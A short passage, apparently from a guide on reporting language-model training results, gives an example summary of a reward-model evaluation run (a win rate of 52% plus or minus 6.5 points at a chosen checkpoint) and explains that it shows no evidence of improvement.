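For the run above, a short version could read: "An eight-billion-parameter reward model, trained on one language model's rankings of responses to 18,000 prompts, scored 13 checkpoints on 1,000 prompts that neither it nor the policy had seen. We did not use the score in training, but it helped us choose step 500. At that step, the corrected win rate against the starting checkpoint was 52%, plus or minus 6.5 points, based on 200 judged prompts. Average length rose from 300 to 320 tokens." A reader can tell from this that the team has no evidence of an improvement and that a loss of a few points remains possible.
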